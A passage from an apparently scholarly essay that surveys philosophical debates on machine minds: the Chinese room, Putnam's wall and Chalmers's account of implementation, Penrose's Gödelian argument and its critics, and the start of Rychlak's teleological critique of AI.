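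Stevan Harnad, a psychologist at Princeton, defended Searle. He denied that anyone in Perlis's example was playing chess, since chess needs a player and there was none. He also thought that levels were irrelevant, because a person following rules about pieces and captures written in an unfamiliar code wouldn't know that he was playing chess either. He argued that Perlis's term "virtual mind" could mean only a system of symbols that people can consistently interpret as if it had a mind. Being interpretable as something is different from being it, since a simulated fire can be interpreted as a fire but doesn't burn anything.

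In *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors*, Harnad (1990) had already described the mistake he saw here. A person reads meaning into something, such as tea leaves, and when challenged defends that interpretation by reading in more meaning. Computer programs make this especially tempting, because a program that can converse will keep supporting the interpretation for as long as anyone talks to it. Harnad was replying to Michael Dyer, a computer scientist at UCLA, who had argued in *Intentionality and Computationalism* that Searle and Harnad left the foundations of AI unchanged. Dyer had listed several ways in which Searle's personality might split or merge once he had memorised the program. Harnad objected that the list omitted the most likely outcome, which was that memorising meaningless symbols would produce no new personality, only boredom and perhaps a headache.

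### Proof or plausibility

Perlis and Harnad also disagreed about what kind of argument the Chinese room is. Perlis thought Searle was trying to disprove computationalism, which would require him to rule out the second mind. Perlis could find nothing against that mind except Searle's opinion that it wasn't there. He said that the man in the room added nothing, since Searle could just as well have pointed at a computer and declared that it didn't understand. Perlis was defending only the possibility that computationalism was true, and he admitted that it was implausible from many perspectives.

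Harnad replied that no thought experiment could be a proof, but that Searle had shown that a plausible thesis has an implausible consequence, which is a good reason to give up the thesis. It remains logically possible that a second mind would appear in Searle, or that he would come to understand Chinese without noticing. Both possibilities can be rejected without proof, as can the logical possibility that a stone understands Chinese.

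He had a good answer, too, to the complaint that the man adds nothing. Ordinarily nobody can be certain whether another thing has a mind without being that thing. Computationalists had unintentionally provided an exception by saying that anything that runs the right program has the mind that goes with it, whatever it is made of. So Searle can run the program himself and report that he understands no Chinese. Harnad called this "Searle's Periscope". But there are now two reports. If somebody asks in Chinese whether the speaker understands Chinese, the answer will be whatever a native speaker would say, and Perlis would want to know why only the English answer counts.

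Harnad's version of the argument is more modest than Searle's. Searle called his refutation decisive, and took it as a logical truth that syntax is not enough for semantics. He supported this with another story, in which the man in the room gets bored and decides to treat the symbols as moves in a game of chess, while a woman looking through the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. Nothing about the symbols' shapes makes them Chinese rather than chess moves. The story is a good argument that shapes alone don't fix a meaning, but a weaker one against Perlis, who attributed the understanding to a process in which thousands of symbols affect one another in definite ways. The Chinese room therefore doesn't succeed as a proof. It has some force as an appeal to plausibility, but it depends on trusting one's intuition about a situation that nobody has been in. Hayes pointed out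 that the idea of a man memorising such a program was a complete fantasy.

### Does the man run the program?

Hayes agreed with Perlis that Searle had misunderstood levels, but his own objection was that the man in the room isn't running the program at all, so it doesn't matter what the man understands.

According to Hayes, instructions cause a computer to act without the computer reading or obeying them. When an instruction reaches the processor, its pattern of voltages puts the circuits into a state that causes the next change, and ordinary physics explains the whole sequence. A programmer looking for a mistake sometimes steps through the code by hand, noting that x is now 17 and working out what must happen next. Hayes called this simulating a run of the program. The code doesn't cause the programmer to do anything, and he can stop whenever he likes. Similarly, Hayes added, a publisher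 isn't legally responsible if someone reads a novel and decides to become a monk.

This distinction mattered to him because computers had excited him by showing how a mere mechanism could respond to what symbols mean. Such an explanation is worthless if one of the parts is a person who reads and understands, because that person's abilities are what it was supposed to explain. Ford had remarked to Hayes that the room puts a thinking person at the point where symbols connect to physical processes, which is where thinking least belongs.

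Hayes allowed one exception. Searle really would be running the program if the rules sank in so deeply that they took control of his body. But he would then be in a kind of coma while something else used his ears and mouth, and it would be natural to call that something a second personality. Hayes suggested testing for this by asking in English how it is going while the Chinese speaker is thinking about a question. If Searle snaps that he is trying to keep track of the rules, the program isn't running, but if the speaker asks in Chinese what those strange noises are, the program is running.

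Ned Block, the fourth participant, doubted that a coma was necessary. He said that deciding to obey a set of rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that the rules control, and that a man who snaps in English is still an implementation, though a faulty one. Perlis noted that computers also put one job aside to work on another, and nobody then says the first program was never running. He added that a Searle in a coma couldn't keep following the rules, so the second mind would collapse.

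Harnad's objection was more damaging. Computationalists had always said that the hardware doesn't matter as long as it goes through the right steps, but Hayes wanted to exclude one piece of hardware because it had a mind. Harnad imagined an abacus with a single bead that moves once, and asked what difference it could make whether a motor or a finger moved it. He thought Hayes was rejecting the testimony of the person carrying out the steps until that person was unconscious, when anything could be attributed to him. If there was a difference between running a program and only going through its steps, Hayes needed a test for it that was not arbitrary and did not mention minds.

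Hayes proposed that something implements a program only if someone can give a complete physical account of how it does so. Nobody can give such an account of a person, so by this test the man in the room does not implement the program. But the test makes the answer depend on the state of neuroscience. If scientists completed the account tomorrow, the man would become an implementation without doing anything differently. Hayes admitted that his notion of implementation was not yet exact.

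Hayes (1993), in *Computers Don't Follow Instructions*, compared the symbols in a processor to the holes in the cards that control a mechanical loom. Nobody supposes that the loom reads them. His simpler reply, which doesn't need the disputed distinction, was that Searle had divided a computer into its central processor, which he played himself, and everything else, which he reduced to a few rules. Searle then found that the processor doesn't understand Chinese, though nobody had claimed that it did. Harnad answered that if Hayes ever produced a test that was not arbitrary, both the Chinese room and much of the computationalism that had relied on the looser idea would have to be reconsidered.

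Searle included Hayes's objection in a list of replies in Scientific American and dismissed them as a group, though he partly agreed with it. In his 1990 address, he wrote that a person doing long division really follows rules, while a machine only behaves as if it did. He concluded that the machine has even less than the man in the room, whereas Hayes took the same difference to show that the man is a poor guide to the machine.

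### Symbols and the world

Harnad thought Searle had shown both that computers lacked something and what it was. A program's symbols mean something only to the people who interpret them. To mean something to the system itself, they must be grounded, which for Harnad requires a causal connection to the things they stand for. The system must be able to recognise, handle, sort and name those things using its senses. He therefore replaced Turing's test with a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must be indistinguishable from a person in conversation and in everything it does in the world. He said that passing this test wouldn't guarantee a mind, but the meaning of the robot's symbols would at least no longer depend on an interpreter.

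Harnad's proposal resembles the robot reply that Searle rejected, but it relies less on symbols. In Searle's robot, the camera turns the scene into symbols before the man receives them, so he can do all the remaining work. Harnad expected most of the work in a real mind to be done without symbols, such as turning light into nerve signals and transforming those signals. A man can't do this work by memorising rules, so Searle can no longer put him in the place of the whole system. Harnad acknowledged that his proposal meant giving up the view that the right program is all a mind needs.

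Hayes answered with the example of a digital camera. Light falling on the sensor creates an electric charge. The charge leaks away at a fixed rate while a clock ticks, and the number of ticks represents the brightness. The rest of the computer stores numbers in the same form. So physics and the machine's construction connect the program's symbol for brightness to the light, without an interpreter. The engineers could have built the camera differently, but the symbol in this machine is still connected to the light.

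Harnad granted that the camera was grounded in a trivial sense, but denied that this justified saying it had beliefs. He also distinguished a computer connected to a sensor from a system made partly of sensors, as he thought people are. He was right that no program can turn a general-purpose computer into a sensor, but this settles less than he wanted. Hayes had never denied that a mind needs hardware, and Harnad did not prove his view that most of the work behind the senses is not symbolic, but only presented it as more probable. Hayes also suggested that people connect with the world largely through language, and Harnad agreed that language might play a large part. Language models, which learn mainly from text, have since made Hayes's suggestion easier to take seriously.

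### The wall that runs a word processor

By 1990 Searle thought that he had conceded too much in the Chinese room, where he had taken it to be a plain fact whether something is running a program. In his address to the American Philosophical Association, and again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he argued that it isn't:

1. On the textbook definition, computation is the manipulation of symbols such as 0 and 1.
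2. No physical property makes something a symbol. A voltage is a 1 only because somebody treats it as a 1.
3. So nobody discovers computation in a physical system. An observer assigns it.
4. Therefore nobody could discover that the brain is, in itself, a digital computer.

Searle contrasted computers with carburettors. Engineers can make a carburettor out of brass or steel, but not out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had written that a group of trained pigeons could carry out a computation. Searle thought that people who welcomed this result should have worried about it. If something counts as a computer whenever someone can assign 0s and 1s to it, then anything counts as a computer. He argued that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure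 of Wordstar, then a popular word processor, and that a large enough wall would be running every program. (Hayes and Ford gave him one of their mock awards partly for this example.) He concluded that "the brain is a digital computer" was not even false, because it had no clear sense.

Defenders of computationalism argued that the work of interpreting can be divided among simpler and simpler parts until none of them needs intelligence. A machine that multiplies six by eight may use a part that can only add, which relies on parts that handle binary digits, and so on down to simple switches. Searle replied that even a switch is in state 1 only if somebody interprets it that way.

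Searle also denied that programs explain anything in the brain. A word processor simulates a typewriter very well, but nobody thinks it explains how typewriters work. When physiologists found nerve fibres in the frog's eye that respond to the edge of a moving object, they explained the result by anatomy and physiology, without referring to any program.

Harnad (1993), in *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation*, accepted Searle's Chinese room argument but rejected his wall argument. He held that not everything is a computer, because not everything has a systematic interpretation, and certainly nothing has every systematic interpretation.

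### A traffic light in the wall

Searle only sketched the claim about the wall. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a detailed version in 1988, and a small example shows how it works. In it, a traffic light changes every minute from green to amber, from amber to red, and from red back to green. Over six minutes, a wall passes through six different states, w1 to w6, because its molecules never return to exactly the same arrangement. Anyone can label these states afterwards.

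| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the wall | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 | w5 | w6 |
| Label | green | amber | red | green | amber | red |

"Green" now means that the wall is in w1 or w4, "amber" that it is in w2 or w5, and "red" that it is in w3 or w6. Under these labels, the wall has gone through the traffic light's states in the right order. The same method works for any machine that runs without input.

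Next, give the traffic light a button for pedestrians.

| Light now | Next if someone presses | Next if nobody presses |
|---|---|---|
| green | amber | green |
| amber | red | red |
| red | green | green |

Suppose that tapping a certain brick counts as pressing the button, and that somebody tapped it during the minutes beginning at 12:00 and 12:03. The old labels still fit everything that happened. But if nobody had tapped during the first minute, the traffic light would have stayed green at 12:01. The wall's state at 12:01 might have been close enough to w2 to count as w2, in which case its label would be "amber", which is wrong. Otherwise, it would have no label. A real traffic light has a circuit that keeps it green until someone presses the button, and nothing in the wall works that way. Over these six minutes there are five chances to tap before the last state, which makes 2⁵ = 32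 possible histories, and the labels cover only one of them.

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) builds its reply on this point. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them, such as a traffic light. To implement one, a system must be set up so that it would go into the right next state for every combination of state and input, even if that combination never occurs. Putnam had reproduced only the sequence of states from a single run. A videotape of someone's life also goes through the right sequence, but it can't go through any other, and Chalmers thought that a thinking thing must at least be able to do that.

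Chalmers then repaired Putnam's argument as far as he could. An object can implement any automaton that takes no input if it contains something that changes reliably, like a clock, and something that stays where it is set, like a dial. Most objects contain both, so a rock probably implements every such automaton. Chalmers took this to show that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind.

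Input makes the labelling harder, but it is still possible if every tap leaves a permanent mark that shows when it happened. The 32 histories then leave the wall in 32 different states, and someone can label each state with the colour the light would have reached. The wall still isn't a traffic light, because it has no lamps, and Putnam had granted that nobody can label inputs and outputs arbitrarily. But one device might answer zero to every number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then answers zero anyway. Their inputs and outputs match, so if the first device has a dial and a record of its inputs, the same method makes it count as implementing the second.

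Chalmers responded by describing a machine's state as a list of the states of its components, a model he calls a combinatorial-state automaton. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the regions must affect one another correctly in every combination of states. An arbitrary object can meet these conditions only if every component keeps a record of all the others. With three components, the object triples in size at each step, and after a hundred steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. No wall can grow like this, so Searle's wall does not run Wordstar.

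Searle had partly foreseen this. He thought that a stricter definition of computation, one that took account of the causal relations between a program's states, could probably exclude the wall, but that symbols would still exist only for an observer. Chalmers agreed that an observer can choose among several descriptions of one system, since a computer may run many programs at once, but held that whether each description is correct is a matter of fact. Searle also accepted that scientists might find the same pattern of events in a brain as in a computer running a program. But he refused to call the pattern computation until somebody used it as such, just as a rock shaped like a chair doesn't function as a chair until someone uses it as one. If computationalists use "computation" to mean only the causal pattern, their disagreement with Searle is mostly about the word.

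The same account provides the test that Harnad had demanded from Hayes, since it mentions causes and parts but not minds. However, it doesn't give Hayes the answer he wanted. Chalmers holds that the marks on paper in the Chinese room affect one another as the program requires, and that the man's help makes no difference. The room therefore implements the program, and if the right program is enough for a mind, there should be two minds there, as Perlis had said. If the man memorises everything, the case is less clear, because the components would then have to be somewhere in his brain, and nobody knows whether they would occupy separate regions.

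### What Chalmers left unanswered

Chalmers listed some of the gaps in his definition. It counts the gigantic fakes as implementations, though they are physically impossible, and he could only suggest a further condition to exclude them. His requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, because ordinary computers move an item of data from one place in memory to another.

A deeper difficulty is whether a mind can depend on things that never happen. In 1989 Tim Maudlin asked about a machine that is supposed to be conscious while it runs a certain program. Suppose someone blocks a connection that the machine isn't using on this run. Everything that happens in the machine stays the same, but it would no longer respond correctly to some other input, so by Chalmers's test it no longer implements the program. It is hard to believe that its experience disappears as a result. Chalmers acknowledged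 the problem and left it for another occasion. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) raised a similar objection, using a weaker claim than Putnam's. It argued that over a limited time every open physical system, including the wall and the traffic light, goes through the states of any given automaton on a particular run. If only what actually happens can produce a mind, this weaker claim is enough for Putnam's argument.

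If implementing the right kind of automaton is enough for a mind, a system that implements several such automata at once should have several minds. Chalmers accepted this for a powerful computer running two AI programs. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, thinks such cases count against the idea that implementing the right automaton is enough.

Searle had attacked that idea in 1980, and an account of implementation is not a defense of it. The account also offers a way out of the dilemma he posed to the Churchlands, since a causal pattern is neither an abstract symbol nor the physics of a particular chip. But someone still has to show that the pattern is what produces a mind. Chalmers thought this was plausible but not obvious, and he called the part he had done the easy half.

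## Penrose: mathematical insight is not an algorithm

Searle was willing to accept that a computer might answer every question as well as a person. Penrose denied this. He argued from two theorems about the limits of formal proof, published by the logician Kurt Gödel in 1931, that mathematicians can see the truth of some statements in a way that no program can reproduce. Much of his argument is mathematical, so specialists could check it line by line.

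### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, stated precisely enough that a computer could check any proof. The standard system for whole numbers is Peano arithmetic, which starts from elementary facts about addition and multiplication. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial, and sound if everything it proves is true.

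According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the first theorem is that any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

Gödel gave every formula a number, so that a statement about numbers could also describe the system's own proofs. For any such system F, he could then construct a sentence G(F) that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F proved G(F), it would also prove that a proof of G(F) exists, because F can verify its own proofs. That amounts to denying G(F), so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G(F), so G(F) is true.

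F can carry out this reasoning itself, and it proves the statement "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F also proved that it is consistent, it would prove G(F), which a consistent F cannot do. So a person who accepts G(F) as true adds only one thing to what F proves, the belief that F is consistent. Anyone who uses Gödel's theorem to argue against AI has to explain how people arrive at that belief.

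### Lucas's game with the mechanist

Long before Penrose, the Oxford philosopher John Lucas had used Gödel's theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine. *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961) describes the argument as a game. A mechanist, who thinks the mind is a machine, proposes a specific machine as a model of it. Lucas treats the machine as a formal system and produces its Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot prove but which he can see is true. The mechanist may add that sentence to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. The mechanist may even build in a routine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever. The routine still has to follow some finite rule, so Lucas can take the rule into account and find a sentence that the whole machine cannot prove.

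Lucas accepted that engineers could build a machine to imitate any given piece of human behaviour. He denied only that a single machine could imitate all of it.

Lucas had to know that the machine was consistent before he could call its Gödel sentence true. Hilary Putnam suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorems would not apply. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional malfunctions of a machine. An inconsistent system proves every statement, while people who notice a contradiction give up one side of it. He concluded that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency. This is a fair defence of human thinking, but Lucas's argument requires confidence in the machine's consistency. He could extend his confidence in himself to the machine only if he knew that it was a copy of him.

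### The halting argument of 1994

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose put the argument in terms of programs that stop or fail to stop. Lucas could have done the same. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on his paper, Lucas (2003) admitted that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies directly to machines, but said that Gödel's had given him something more.

A program that searches the even numbers for one ending in 7 will obviously run for ever. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem will also run for ever, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. Penrose asked whether a single program could contain all the methods by which people could establish that a computation never stops.

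1. List all the programs that take a single whole number as input, and number them. Write C(q, n) for the computation in which program q runs on the number n.
2. Assume that people's methods amount to one program, A. Given q and n, A stops if it establishes that C(q, n) never stops, and otherwise runs for ever. This is the premise that mathematicians use one fixed procedure.
3. Assume that A is sound, so that whenever A(q, n) stops, C(q, n) really does run for ever.
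4. Use A only to ask what programs do when they run on their own numbers. A(n, n) depends on the single number n, so some program in the list carries it out. Suppose it is program 4127. Then A(n, n) and C(4127, n) are the same computation for every n.
5. Let n be 4127 too. A(4127, 4127) and C(4127, 4127) are then the same computation.
6. If this computation stopped, it would follow from step 3 that it runs for ever. So it never stops.
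7. A would have to stop in order to report this, so A never establishes it.
8. We have just established it, so A does not contain all our methods. This takes two more premises: that we know A to be sound, and that we could recognise A as our own procedure if somebody showed it to us.

In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, Feferman (1995) identified the mathematics as a variant of an argument Turing gave in 1937. Nobody disputes steps 1 to 7, but step 8 is a problem because step 3 only assumed that A is sound. From that assumption we can conclude only that if A is sound, this computation runs forever, and a program can derive that conditional as well as we can. To conclude that the computation does run forever, we have to know that A is sound.

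Penrose worded his conclusion to allow for this. He claimed that mathematicians do not find mathematical truth by using an algorithm they can know to be sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepted this claim but saw no threat to AI in it. If people's reasoning is a sound formal system, one would expect them to be unable to establish that it is sound.

The word "know" makes the argument more careful than Lucas's. The argument also assumes less than Penrose had in *The Emperor's New Mind*, where he defended the reliability of mathematicians by saying that their minds make direct contact with a Platonic world of ideas. In 1994 he required A to be right only about which computations run for ever. Penrose (1996), replying to nine reviews of the 1994 book in the journal *Psyche*, pointed out that even the weakest Platonist thinks such questions have definite answers.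 Critics of the earlier book had also objected that mathematicians' reasoning might be unsound, or that nobody could ever know the algorithm behind it. Penrose discussed both possibilities in a long chapter of the 1994 book.

Feferman, a leading logician, found a series of technical errors in the new book, several of which came from confusing ordinary consistency with a stronger property. Penrose accepted the corrections. Feferman agreed that the errors did not affect the main argument, though he thought Penrose had largely wasted his effort on it. Feferman himself found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said Penrose's argument did not strengthen that conviction.

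### An algorithm that nobody can vouch for

Penrose considered the possibility that mathematicians run on a sound algorithm but cannot tell that it is sound. He argued that if they could write it down and understand it, they would find a set of axioms and rules. They would recognise the axioms as true, since they use them, and they would hardly rely on rules they considered dubious, so they could see that the algorithm was sound.

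Chalmers called this one of the least convincing sections in the book. A program that simulated a whole brain, like many neural networks, would take in a statement, process it and eventually answer yes or no. It would not look like a list of axioms. Logicians can convert any such program into an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program. A mathematician could study them for a lifetime without being able to tell whether they were valid.

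Chalmers thought that even if neuroscientists discovered which algorithm a mathematician's brain runs, this would not help Penrose's argument. The mathematician would then know something from observation that the algorithm alone could not have supplied, so there would be no contradiction if that knowledge let him see that the algorithm's Gödel sentence is true.

Penrose also questioned how the algorithm could have arisen if it was too complicated for anyone to grasp. It would have to deal correctly with questions beyond the reach of standard set theory, and no ancestor's survival had depended on those. He thought natural selection had favoured a general capacity for understanding, which people later applied to mathematics. This is a plausible account of how mathematical ability evolved, but it gives no reason to think the general capacity is non-computational, because it is also consistent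 with the view that understanding is a kind of computation.

He also considered engineers who build a mathematical robot out of neural networks, simulated evolution and random inputs. The robot might be unimaginably complicated, but its makers would know the procedures that produced it. Penrose argued that they could use these procedures to construct a formal system containing everything that such robots would ever assert with complete confidence. His case depended on whether those assertions would be free of error.

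### Mathematicians make mistakes

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, wrote in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong* (1995) that the argument went wrong as soon as Penrose assumed that mathematicians are sound. His example was Alfred Kempe, who published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879. The mathematical community accepted the proof for eleven years before anyone published the flaw in it, and McDermott saw no reason to think that any other period was different.

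Hayes and Ford made a related objection when they gave Penrose one of their mock awards. They said his speaker must assume both that he is logically consistent and that he can see the truth of every true mathematical sentence. They were right about consistency, but the second assumption is stronger than the 1994 version requires. In that version the speaker needs to see only the one truth that A misses, though he must be able to see it whatever A turns out to be.

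Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that he was concerned with what they can perceive in principle. He imagined robots that put a star on the statements they considered unassailable, which explains McDermott's title. To remove the occasional mistake, he imagined an enormous number of simulated robots with different random influences, and kept the statements they agreed on. McDermott answered that mathematicians depend on teachers, on colleagues and on being interested in the problem, so the simulation would have to include billions of copies of the universe. He added that it wasn't clear how anyone would find the mathematicians in them.

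McDermott did extract a valid result from this part of the book. In the example, the mathematical community has 500 years to decide whether a fairly short program stops and another 500 to look for mistakes in its answer, and no wrong answer ever gets through. A program this reliable must leave some case unanswered. But Penrose needed a case that people could answer. To find it, they would need to have a program that reproduced the whole community and its surroundings, and prove that it never let an error through.

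McDermott thought part of the confusion came from the term "formal system". A computer is a formal system in the sense that it passes from state to state by fixed rules, but its output need not be a consistent set of theorems. He could write a program that responds to any statement P by printing "P and not-P". The program's rules would be consistent even though its output was contradictory. So if somebody showed him the code for his own mind, he would have no reason to believe that all its conclusions were true.

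McDermott also complained that Penrose wanted unassailable truth to be "both informal and guaranteed accurate", and could not see how that was possible. Penrose answered that this was his point. If a computer could check the guarantee, Gödel's theorems would apply to the guarantee, and people who trusted it could see a further truth beyond it. He warned that anyone who thought mathematical reasoning fundamentally unsound was undermining the whole of science. But McDermott's objection doesn't assume that it is unsound. Mathematicians may be excellent at finding and correcting their errors even if nobody could ever certify that all their conclusions were correct.

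In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), McCarthy argued that Penrose had used kinds of reasoning that he denied to machines. Penrose reasoned about theories in general, and McCarthy saw no obstacle to a program doing the same. A program can construct the Gödel sentence of its own system or of another. Penrose also accepted conclusions provisionally, for instance because they gave the simplest explanation, while the machines he imagined could only deduce. Programs can reason provisionally too, using the nonmonotonic logics that McCarthy had helped to develop. A human opponent can go beyond each new system a program adopts, which takes the contest into the theory of infinite ordinal numbers. McCarthy found it implausible that the powers of human thought depended on that theory.

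### Certainty about oneself

Penrose regarded one argument as the central new one and was surprised that only Chalmers had commented on it in detail. In this argument, a mathematician supposes that her methods of proof are exactly those of the system F. She holds that her methods are sound, so F must be sound. The larger system F′, which adds the statement "I am F" to F, must then be sound too, so its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true. But she has worked this out by her own methods from the supposition that she is F, and those are the resources of F′. F′ should therefore be able to prove G(F′), which is impossible, so she concludes that she is not F. The argument avoids the question of whether a mathematician could inspect an algorithm and see that it is sound.

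Chalmers at first could find nothing obviously wrong with this argument. With help from Daryl McCullough, a computer scientist, he came to suspect the premise "my methods are sound". He showed that anyone, human or computer, who is unshakeably certain of being consistent falls into contradiction.

1. Construct a sentence G that is true exactly when the thinker does not believe it.
2. If the thinker believed G, it would believe that it believes G. It would also believe, because of what G means, that it does not. Its beliefs would be inconsistent.
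3. The thinker can follow step 2. So it knows that if its beliefs are consistent, then it does not believe G, which makes G true.
4. If it is also certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that G is true. It now believes G, and by step 2 its beliefs are inconsistent.

None of these steps involves an algorithm. Chalmers concluded that Penrose had blamed the contradiction on the wrong assumption. Perhaps people are sound but cannot know it with the certainty the argument requires.

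McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, illustrated this with a thought experiment. Scientists connect probes to a woman's brain so that a "yes" light flashes when she believes the answer to a question is yes, and a "no" light flashes when she believes it is no. They ask her whether the "no" light will flash. If she believes it won't, it flashes, and if she believes it will, only the "yes" light does. She can avoid error only by having no belief on the matter. Thinking harder won't help, because if she reasons that her beliefs are always right and so the "no" light will stay dark, that conclusion makes it flash. McCullough therefore thought Penrose had shown only that nobody could ever convince him that his own reasoning was computable.

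Penrose replied that his argument had never needed the mathematician to know that he was F, only to suppose it. He also restricted the mathematician's assertions to whether given computations run for ever. He argued that a thinker who made only such assertions, and was always right, could not be a computer. The thinker could privately reflect on its own reliability without contradiction, because Chalmers's sentence G is about what the thinker believes and so is not one of the questions it has to answer.

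The restriction answers Chalmers's objection for a non-computational thinker, which can therefore be certain of its own soundness on these questions. A computer cannot, because for a computer "this program never asserts G" would be a statement about a computation that runs for ever, and the contradiction would return. But Penrose still had to show that people are entitled to this certainty. He thought this certainty was part of trusting mathematical proof at all. A computationalist can accept the same reasoning and conclude that people have less right to be certain than they suppose.

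McCullough also objected that if Penrose's argument refutes a computational theory of the mind, it seems to refute any mathematical theory of the mind. The sentence that causes the trouble requires only a mathematical description of what a person believes, whether or not a computer could work it out. This was a difficulty for Penrose because he expected a future science to explain the brain in mathematical but noncomputable terms. He partly agreed, accepting that the missing theory would have to go beyond even imaginary machines with a built-in ability to tell which programs stop, and he wrote that understanding seemed "something very mysterious".

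Logicians have since tried to state the new argument precisely. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, found that it seems to need a notion of truth that applies to all statements, including those about truth itself, and that its premises are then inconsistent. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, showed that no consistent theory can express it in a straightforward way. He found a reasonable theory in which Penrose's general strategy leads to a sound argument, but judged that argument implausible on intuitive grounds. Raatikainen lists Putnam, Feferman and Shapiro among authors who have found the simpler arguments from Gödel's theorems flawed.

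Gödel claimed less than Penrose. In a 1951 lecture quoted by Feferman, he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems the mind can never solve. He believed the first of these but did not think he could prove it. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, set out principles about truth and about what an idealised human mind could prove. Gödel's either/or conclusion follows from these principles, but results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the principles are not enough to prove that the mind is not a machine. Since the principles seem to cover everything that Lucas and the early Penrose assumed, Koellner hoped to have put their arguments to rest.

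### A brain that does more than compute

Penrose wanted a scientific account of understanding, so he looked in quantum theory for a physical process that no computer could simulate. In that theory an object can be in a combination of states, and only one of them remains after a measurement. He proposed that gravity makes such combinations unstable, so that they collapse even without a measurement. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells. The selection of the surviving state would be non-computable, and it might adjust the connections of thousands of cells at once. Penrose admitted that the theory governing this selection did not yet exist. He also agreed with Stanley Klein, one of his reviewers, that it was hard to explain how a quantum state could last inside the tubes or pass from one cell to the next. Chalmers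 asked why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to consciousness any more than computations should. Penrose had independent reasons for wanting a new quantum theory, but without the argument from Gödel there is little reason to think that it would have anything to do with mathematical insight.

### What machine proofs change

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn round, in every number of dimensions. Human mathematicians had not proved the three-dimensional case until 2025. The proof is also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November an AI-assisted proof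 settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859.

These proofs refute the view that machines cannot do creative mathematics. Feferman held a version of this view in 1995, when he wrote that mathematicians find proofs by combining informal reasoning, insight and inspiration, and that machines cannot share the understanding this takes. He was right that nobody finds a difficult proof by trying every possible proof, since there are far too many. But machines can't do that either, so the models must have had some way of selecting promising ideas.

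The proofs also count against some of what Penrose expected. *Shadows of the Mind* contains a dialogue with a robot that is a better mathematician than any human. Penrose explained in 1996 that he had imagined the robot only to derive an absurdity from it, and that he did not believe a computer could even converse so fluently. Maudlin had objected that a person says only a finite number of things in a lifetime, so some program could produce them all. Penrose replied that such a program would be a gigantic table of stored answers, and that whoever filled in the mathematical ones would need to understand them. That was a good reply to Maudlin, but it does not apply to a proof that a machine was the first to find.

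Penrose never claimed that there was a particular theorem that people could prove and no machine could. In his in-principle argument, the program A may certify any number of difficult cases, but it fails on the one constructed from its own code. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of the kind he considered, that a certain program searching for a counterexample will run for ever. A machine could therefore help to prove it without contradicting his argument. Lucas, too, had granted that a machine could imitate any given piece of human thinking.

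Penrose's argument concerns formal systems such as Lean. If Lean is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. Mathematicians who trust Lean will accept that sentence as true. A language model can explain why they should, and it can also state that if Lean is consistent, the sentence is true. But to conclude that the sentence is true, both the model and the mathematician must assume that Lean is consistent, which Lean cannot prove.

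Nobody can use the argument directly against the models either, because step 3 requires a procedure that never makes mistakes, and the models do. But the models weaken Penrose's case that no known method of building machines could produce a mathematician. Engineers made them by training neural networks, much as he had imagined for his robots, and they are too complicated for anyone to certify. McDermott had written in 1995 that nothing in Penrose's argument ruled out algorithms "just as good, and just as fallible, as human mathematicians".

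## Rychlak: human reasoning needs purpose and opposites

Rychlak came to AI from an older dispute within psychology. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner had explained what people do by the stimuli and rewards they had encountered, and refused to speculate about what happened between stimulus and response. From the late 1950s cognitive psychologists explained that step with processes modelled on computer programs. Most of their colleagues thought this a great improvement. Rychlak thought it changed little, because on both accounts whatever comes out of a person must first have gone in. His student Vaughn (1993), in *Is the learning process predicational or mediational?*, wrote that modelling people on computers made them no more like agents than modelling them on rats had.

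In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Reason* (1991), Rychlak turned this complaint on AI. He did not think the field had got everything wrong. In his view a computer imitates what people do once they have settled on a premise, but not how they settle on it. Four years later Rychlak (1995), in *A Teleological Critique of Modern Cognitivism*, summed up his case in four points:

1. Nobody needs to mention purposes to explain a machine, but human reasoning makes no sense without them.
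2. The theory of computers describes them from the outside, while a theory of human reasoning has to take the reasoner's point of view.
3. A machine is limited to mediation, which means passing on or combining what it receives. People use predication, which means giving a thing meaning by placing it under a broader idea.
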